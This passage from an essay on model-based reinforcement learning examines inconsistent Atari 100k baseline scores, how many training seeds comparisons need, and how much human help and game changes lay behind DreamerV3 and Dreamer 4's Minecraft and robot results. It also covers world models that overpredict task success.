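The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of average. After 100,000 training steps on Breakout, DreamerV3 averaged 7.9 points in Mete and colleagues' runs and 60.7 in the STORI study by Barsainyan and colleagues. Random variation between seeds is probably not the main cause of the gap, although the STORI study used only three runs, with a standard deviation of 41.9. If that is the usual sample standard deviation, even the worst of the three runs scored at least 12 points, while the median of Mete and colleagues' ten runs was 8.

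Mete and colleagues ran the official DreamerV3 implementation, and Barsainyan and colleagues ran another programmer's PyTorch version. DreamerV3's developers also probably revised the algorithm or its settings over time, because the published Breakout score differs between papers. *HarmonyDream* (2023) lists 31 and reports 24 from its own run of the official code of the time. Lim and colleagues' 2025 comparison also uses about 31, but *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists 10 and reports 8.6 from its own reproduction. The PyTorch version may follow the older algorithm or settings.

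That cannot be the whole explanation, because STORM also scored higher in STORI, and both groups took STORM's code from the same repository. These are the average scores on the four games in both studies.

| Game | DreamerV3, Barsainyan and colleagues | DreamerV3, Mete and colleagues | STORM, Barsainyan and colleagues | STORM, Mete and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 60.7 | 7.9 | 24.2 | 12.2 |
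| Boxing | 84.2 | 79.3 | 86.2 | 58.4 |
| Gopher | 3,235 | 1,356 | 3,812 | 1,601 |
| Bank Heist | 562 | 79 | 1,016 | 378 |

Barsainyan and colleagues report higher scores than Mete and colleagues in all eight comparisons, which suggests that something in how they set up or evaluated the games helped both agents. They averaged 100 test episodes and Mete and colleagues averaged 20, but extra episodes only make an average more precise and don't tend to raise it. Neither paper gives enough detail to identify the cause.

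Small differences in settings can affect scores. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that DreamerV3 and Dopamine, a widely used set of model-free baselines, have different default image resolutions, available actions and discount factors for Atari. *HarmonyDream* notes that scores from separate test episodes differ from scores averaged over training.

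One rerun of a baseline can shift the overall mean by more than the gains reported for many new methods. On Crazy Climber, the 2026 reproduction scored 47,130, while the published score was 86,225. That difference alone changes the mean across the 26 games by six points. A new method therefore looks much better when compared with the rerun than with the published score.

### How many runs a comparison needs

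Agarwal and colleagues trained five model-free algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 Atari 100k games, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. Most papers on this benchmark used three or five runs. The median score varied so much between samples that reliable comparisons needed 50 to 100 runs. When they compared SPR, one of the five algorithms, with a copy of its scores raised by 25%, they needed about 25 runs to detect the difference using the median.

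This uncertainty was large enough to reverse published rankings. OTR had a higher published median than DER, a version of Rainbow tuned for small amounts of data, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be better. DER also appeared to score lower than CURL, but CURL's published result used the best score reached during training instead of the score at the end. Scored the same way, DER did far better than CURL's published result.

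The usual error bars can hide failed runs. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO and soft actor-critic 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about a third of the score distributions were compatible with a bell curve. Others were lopsided or had two peaks, one for runs that learned and one for runs that did not. On a pendulum task, 30% of PPO's runs failed, and their scores fell outside one standard deviation of the mean.

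If seven of ten runs score 800 and three score 0, the mean is 560 and the standard deviation is 386, so the reported range of one standard deviation around the mean is 174 to 946. At the same 30% failure rate, an experiment with only three seeds would show no failures about a third of the time. Sparse-reward tasks are especially likely to split runs into successes and failures because some runs never find the reward.

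Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs as a share of the task's full range of scores. In the example, that distance is 800 points on the Control Suite's 1,000-point scale, or 80%. By this measure, TD-MPC varied less on the Control Suite than the other three algorithms they compared, TD-MPC2, PPO and soft actor-critic, so relying on a learned model does not by itself make results erratic. TD-MPC was also the most data-efficient of the four.

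Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that rigorous benchmarking takes too much computation to be the main source of evidence. They ran eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small classic tasks to get nearly exact results to check against. They then simulated benchmark studies with 10 to 1,000 seeds per task. When all tasks counted equally, the usual 95% confidence intervals missed the true value too often unless a study had at least about 100 seeds. Reliably identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more when the leading algorithms performed similarly.

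*JEDI* reports that DIAMOND takes 98 hours per run. At that rate, 100 seeds on all 26 games would take one graphics processor 29 years. The same number of runs would take about seven months with DreamerV3, which Mete and colleagues measured at 115 minutes per run.

The number of seeds needed, however, depends on the size of the difference between methods. If one method succeeds in all ten runs and another fails in all ten, we don't need 100 runs of each to tell which is better. Jordan and colleagues' figures matter most when a paper claims a difference of a few percentage points, which is common. Their tasks are far simpler than Atari, so the exact numbers may not apply there.

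Jordan and colleagues surveyed 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference. Of these, 91% compared performance on benchmarks and 35% included what Jordan and colleagues call scientific testing, a controlled experiment to find out how an algorithm works. They argue that researchers should run such tests first and then use benchmarks to check that an idea still works outside the laboratory.

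In one example, Jordan and colleagues compared two agents in a small maze of four rooms, where a third of moves go astray. A goal ten steps away gives a reward of 5, and another 17 steps away gives 10. One agent gets a bonus for rarely tried actions, and the other starts its episodes in rarely visited places. Jordan and colleagues calculated the best possible value of every position in the maze and measured how close each agent came. Starting in rarely visited places improved the policy across more of the maze, but neither method came close to the best values. A benchmark score would have measured only which agent collected more reward from the usual starting point.

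### What re-analysis can show without new runs

Re-analysis takes almost no computing time, but it depends on what researchers publish. Mete and colleagues' three summaries per game were enough to trace the gain to two games and to show that two runs produced most of Krull's average. But the pooled interquartile mean that Agarwal and colleagues recommend and a confidence interval for the 153% both require the score of every run, which Agarwal and colleagues released for their own experiments.

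It is also unclear from the published scores why two runs in Krull did so well. Optimism may have led to a strategy that DreamerV3 rarely finds, or the high scores may be due to chance. Running both agents on Krull with more seeds would help to distinguish these explanations, and each run takes about two hours.

Explaining the Breakout discrepancy would take a slightly larger experiment. Running the official DreamerV3 code and the PyTorch version in each group's game setup, with ten seeds per combination, would show how much of the gap comes from the code and how much from the setup. That is 40 runs, or a little over three days of computing if each takes about two hours.

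## Results from robots and open-world games

Physical robots and open-world games combine difficulties that most experiments vary one at a time. Objects slip, cameras miss part of the scene, and reward may come only on success. Agents with learned models have handled these difficulties together, but in each case people helped with demonstrations, extra rewards or changes to the game. Success rates are hard to interpret without the details of that help.

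### Robots trained without a simulator

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) ran DreamerV2 on four physical robots, with the same settings and no simulator. A four-legged robot that began on its back learned to roll over, stand and walk in about an hour. Its reward was dense and staged. One term rewarded being upright, three rewarded holding the hips, shoulders and knees near a standing pose, and one rewarded forward speed. Each term counted only while the earlier ones were at least 70% satisfied. Soft actor-critic learned to roll over but not to stand. Wu and colleagues then pushed the DreamerV2 robot with a pole, and within ten minutes of further training it withstood light pushes and got back on its feet after hard ones. However, the published curves show only one training run.

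A robot arm that moved balls from one bin to another had rarer rewards. It earned 1 point for grasping a ball, lost 1 for dropping it in the same bin, and earned 10 for dropping it in the other. Two model-free agents, Rainbow and PPO, learned only to grasp a ball and drop it in the same bin, for a net reward of zero. Dreamer learned to carry balls to the other bin, and within eight hours was moving 2.5 a minute. Wu and colleagues had simplified the movements by letting the arm move up and down only while it held a ball and by making the gripper open automatically above the correct bin.

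Acting twice per second, the trained arm delivered a ball about every 48 actions. The untrained arm rarely earned the same reward and took about two hours to start improving, so how sparse a reward is depends on the agent's skill as well as the task.

In the robot-arm trials described earlier, Li and colleagues gave a reward only for success. They also trained SLOPE, their reward-shaping method, on the same arm for 15,000 steps, with two cameras and no simulator training. The table gives success rates over 20 trials, with human intervention rates in parentheses.

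| Method | Press a button | Push a cube to a target | Pick up a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 45% (16.8%) | 0% (46.5%) | 0% (45.3%) |
| MoDem | 65% (10.0%) | 15% (18.4%) | 35% (24.0%) |
| DEMO3 | 100% (11.1%) | 15% (19.1%) | 20% (23.2%) |
| SLOPE | 100% (7.3%) | 65% (18.2%) | 65% (21.3%) |

SLOPE's lead over MoDem in pushing, 13 successes to 3, is unlikely to be luck. Its lead in picking up the cube was 13 to 7, and two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about 11% of the time. The trials measure how well a trained agent performs, so they don't show how much the result would vary if Li and colleagues repeated the training.

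People recorded demonstrations, one each for the button and pushing tasks and ten for picking up the cube. They also supplied the reward by judging whether each attempt had succeeded. After every episode they reset the scene and put the object in a new random position, and they took control when the robot went wrong. Half of each training batch came from stored demonstrations and human interventions. If the intervention rate is the share of training steps under human control, a person guided the arm for about 3,200 of SLOPE's 15,000 steps on the cube-picking task, or a little over five minutes.

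The reward was therefore sparse, but the agent did not have to find it unaided, so the trials are better evidence about learning from a few successes than about finding the first one. Soft actor-critic never succeeded on either cube task, even though the operator's intervention rate was more than twice that for SLOPE.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft combines randomness, hidden information and rare rewards. To get a diamond, a player must gather wood, then make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds, which lie deep underground. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes.

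In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues reported that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data or a hand-made series of easier tasks. In each episode, the agent received 1 point the first time it obtained each of 12 items, from a log to the diamond. It also lost 0.01 points for each heart of health lost and gained 0.01 for each one restored.

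They also changed the game:

- **Breaking blocks:** a player normally holds a button for a few seconds, or hundreds of steps, to break a block. An untrained agent choosing at random among 25 actions would hold it for 400 steps with a probability of about $10^{-559}$. Hafner and colleagues made blocks break within a few steps.
- **Crafting:** the agent makes a tool with a single action instead of moving items around a menu with the mouse.
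- **Memory:** one of the agent's inputs lists the largest number of each item it has held so far in the episode. It therefore doesn't need to remember which rewards it has already collected.
- **Episode end:** the original test environment stopped as soon as the player broke diamond ore, often before the player had picked up the diamond. Hafner and colleagues let the episode continue until the player died or 30 minutes had passed.

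The 12 rewards matter because Dreamer discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step. At 20 steps per second, a reward 17 seconds away keeps about 37% of its value, and one 100 seconds away keeps about 0.25%. If the only reward were for a diamond found ten minutes into the episode, it would be worth about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ at the start. A learned value function could not distinguish such a small value from zero, so with this discount the agent would need the intermediate rewards even if its model were perfect. These rewards also lead the agent through the tools in the right order. Hafner and colleagues call the task's reward sparse, but it is semi-sparse by the definitions used here.

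All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. This is weak evidence that the agent can find diamonds reliably, because each run contains at least 2,800 episodes. An earlier version of the paper reports a success rate of only 0.4% per episode at the end of training. At that rate, even 1,000 episodes would include at least one success 98% of the time.

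The comparison with model-free agents is more informative because all the agents had the same rewards and the same changes to the game. DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points per episode, IMPALA 7.1, Rainbow 6.3 and PPO 5.1, and none of the model-free agents found a diamond. Hafner and colleagues tuned IMPALA and Rainbow for Minecraft but ran DreamerV3 and PPO with the same settings as on their other benchmarks. All the agents had the same number of game steps, but the amount of computation differed because PPO reuses each step far less.

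DreamerV3 may cope with rare rewards partly because its model can learn without them. On 14 other tasks, Hafner and colleagues prevented either the reward and value predictions or the reconstruction of observations from shaping the model's internal representation. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction, which gives the model something to learn from at every step, even without a reward.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings

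*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) set a harder version of the task. Its agent, Dreamer 4, learned only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without practising in the real game. It used a mouse and keyboard, crafted items through the game's menus and had 60 minutes per episode. First, a large video model learned to predict the next frame. The agent then learned to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally improved its policy by reinforcement learning inside the video model.

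Dreamer 4 found a diamond in seven of 1,000 test episodes (0.7%), the first success without practice in Minecraft itself. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.3% and 1.4%.

The rewards were much denser than "find a diamond" suggests. Hafner and colleagues divided the game into 20 tasks, such as "mine iron ore" or "craft a furnace", each with its own reward for success. During the test, they gave the agent a fixed sequence of 25 instructions, starting with ten logs and ending with the diamond, so it did not have to work out that it needed a furnace.

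| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no instructions | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, with instructions | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| World model and imitation, no instructions | 38.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| World model and imitation, with instructions | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Dreamer 4: the same, plus training in imagination | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

With the world model in place, instructions that divided the task into steps raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.1% to 16.9%, and training in imagination raised it to 29.0%. The instructions also replaced part of the agent's memory, because the model retains only the last 9.6 seconds of play, while the list of instructions records what the agent has already made.

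Finding the diamond remained the hardest step. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 290 episodes and found a diamond in seven of them. These counts do not show whether, in the others, it died, ran out of time or dug in the wrong places.

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that a group of agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model beat the game, and that none of their programs used a server command. Such a model has already learned a great deal about Minecraft from its training data, so this result does not test whether an agent can learn from rare rewards. *Embodied Graph* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It compares a new world model with DreamerV3, PPO and Rainbow in Minecraft over three training runs, and reports the share of episodes that succeed, which is more useful than the share of runs that ever succeed. Its average time to success leaves out failed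 episodes, so an agent that succeeds only in easy worlds can look fast.

### World models that predict success too often

Dreamer 4 improved by training inside a learned model, and researchers increasingly use such models to test robots too. Both uses work only if the model correctly predicts when an action will fail. Hafner and colleagues chose half of their training sequences because the player had completed one of the 20 tasks, so they trained the model to predict how the game behaves only on the other, unselected half. Including the selected half would have overrepresented successes and led the model to generate what they call "optimistic" futures.

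Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, found that released robot models often have this problem. They took successful demonstrations and altered the actions partway through, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early. They replayed the altered actions in a simulator to see which ones failed, then checked what the model predicted. On LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the model Cosmos Policy rated 79% of 484 failures as likely successes, giving them a value above 0.5.

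The model was also barely sensitive to what the robot did. It assigned an average value of 0.601 to failures and 0.603 to successes, and it told them apart no better than guessing. On another set, LIBERO-10, it made the opposite mistake and rated nearly all attempts as failures, including 99.7% of the successful ones. A model that rates most attempts as failures can therefore still be unable to recognise failure.

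Xu and colleagues give a simple explanation. Suppose the training data contain only one action for each situation, $a = \pi(x)$. For any predictor $f(x, a)$ of success, there is another that ignores the action,

$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x)),$$

and fits the data exactly as well. Training on these data alone gives no reason to prefer the predictor that responds to actions. The same gap in the data misled the agent that never tried the right-hand door a second time. The proof shows only that a model *can* ignore the action without a penalty, not that trained networks do so for this reason.

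The consequences for testing are serious. Let $p$ be a policy's true success rate, $s$ the share of real successes that the model rates as successes, and $f$ the share of real failures that it rates as successes. The success rate measured inside the model is

$$q = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

On LIBERO-Goal, the released model has $s = 0.695$ and $f = 0.791$. After Xu and colleagues retrained it on altered actions whose outcomes they had checked, $s$ fell to 0.62 and $f$ to 0.302. The results below assume that these rates apply to whole policies.

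| True success rate | Measured in the released model | Measured in the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77% | 37% |
| 50% | 74% | 46% |
| 90% | 70% | 59% |

The released model would rank the three policies in reverse order. The retrained model would rank them correctly but greatly understate the differences between them. This is only an illustration, because real failures may differ from the altered demonstrations, and Xu and colleagues did not test how well the models rank policies.

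The problem also appeared on a physical arm that moved a cup. A video model trained on successful demonstrations predicted an outcome closer to success than failure for 27 of 30 failed attempts, and retraining reduced this to 10 of 30. The measure compares images and somewhat overstates the problem, since human raters judged 8 of 15 predicted videos to show success where the measure counted 13. Retraining did not improve the robots' task performance in simulation, where the average success rate was 96.6%, compared with 96.8% for a model retrained only on the original data.

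The flaw matters most when testers use a model to look for failures. *DreamTest* (2026) describes a method that replaces the environment with a recurrent world model like Dreamer's, which predicts whether a trained agent will fail from a given starting configuration. Testers can rerun each predicted failure in the real environment and discard false alarms. This check misses real failures that the model predicts as successes, because testers don't rerun those.

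Agents that keep practising in the real environment have some protection from their models' errors. If DayDreamer's model predicts a successful grasp but the robot arm drops the ball, the failed grasp goes into the training data. Dreamer 4 and the models that Xu and colleagues tested had no such correction.

### Separating the obstacles

DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 and the robot arms show that an agent with a learned model can succeed when randomness, hidden information and rare reward occur together, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would. The best estimates come from Minecraft, but Dreamer 4's 1,000 test episodes all used one trained agent, and another training run could do better or worse. Each robot result comes from one laboratory's setup, and researchers have little reason to publish experiments in which the robot failed to learn.

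The cause of the remaining failures is even harder to identify. DreamerV3 misses the diamond in 99.6% of episodes, possibly because of random monsters, ore hidden behind rock, or the long gap before the last reward. The changes to the game do not help separate these explanations, because Hafner and colleagues made them all before training and did not report results without them. Dreamer 4's instructions come closer to a controlled test, but they changed two things at once by dividing up the task and keeping track of progress.

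Separating the effects of determinism, full observability and dense reward would take eight versions of Minecraft, one for each combination. For example, the world could be the same in every episode and have no monsters, ore could be visible through rock, and the agent could get an added reward for approaching the next resource. Each DreamerV3 run on Minecraft took about nine days on one graphics processor, so ten runs of each version would take around 710 days, or a little over a week on 80 processors.
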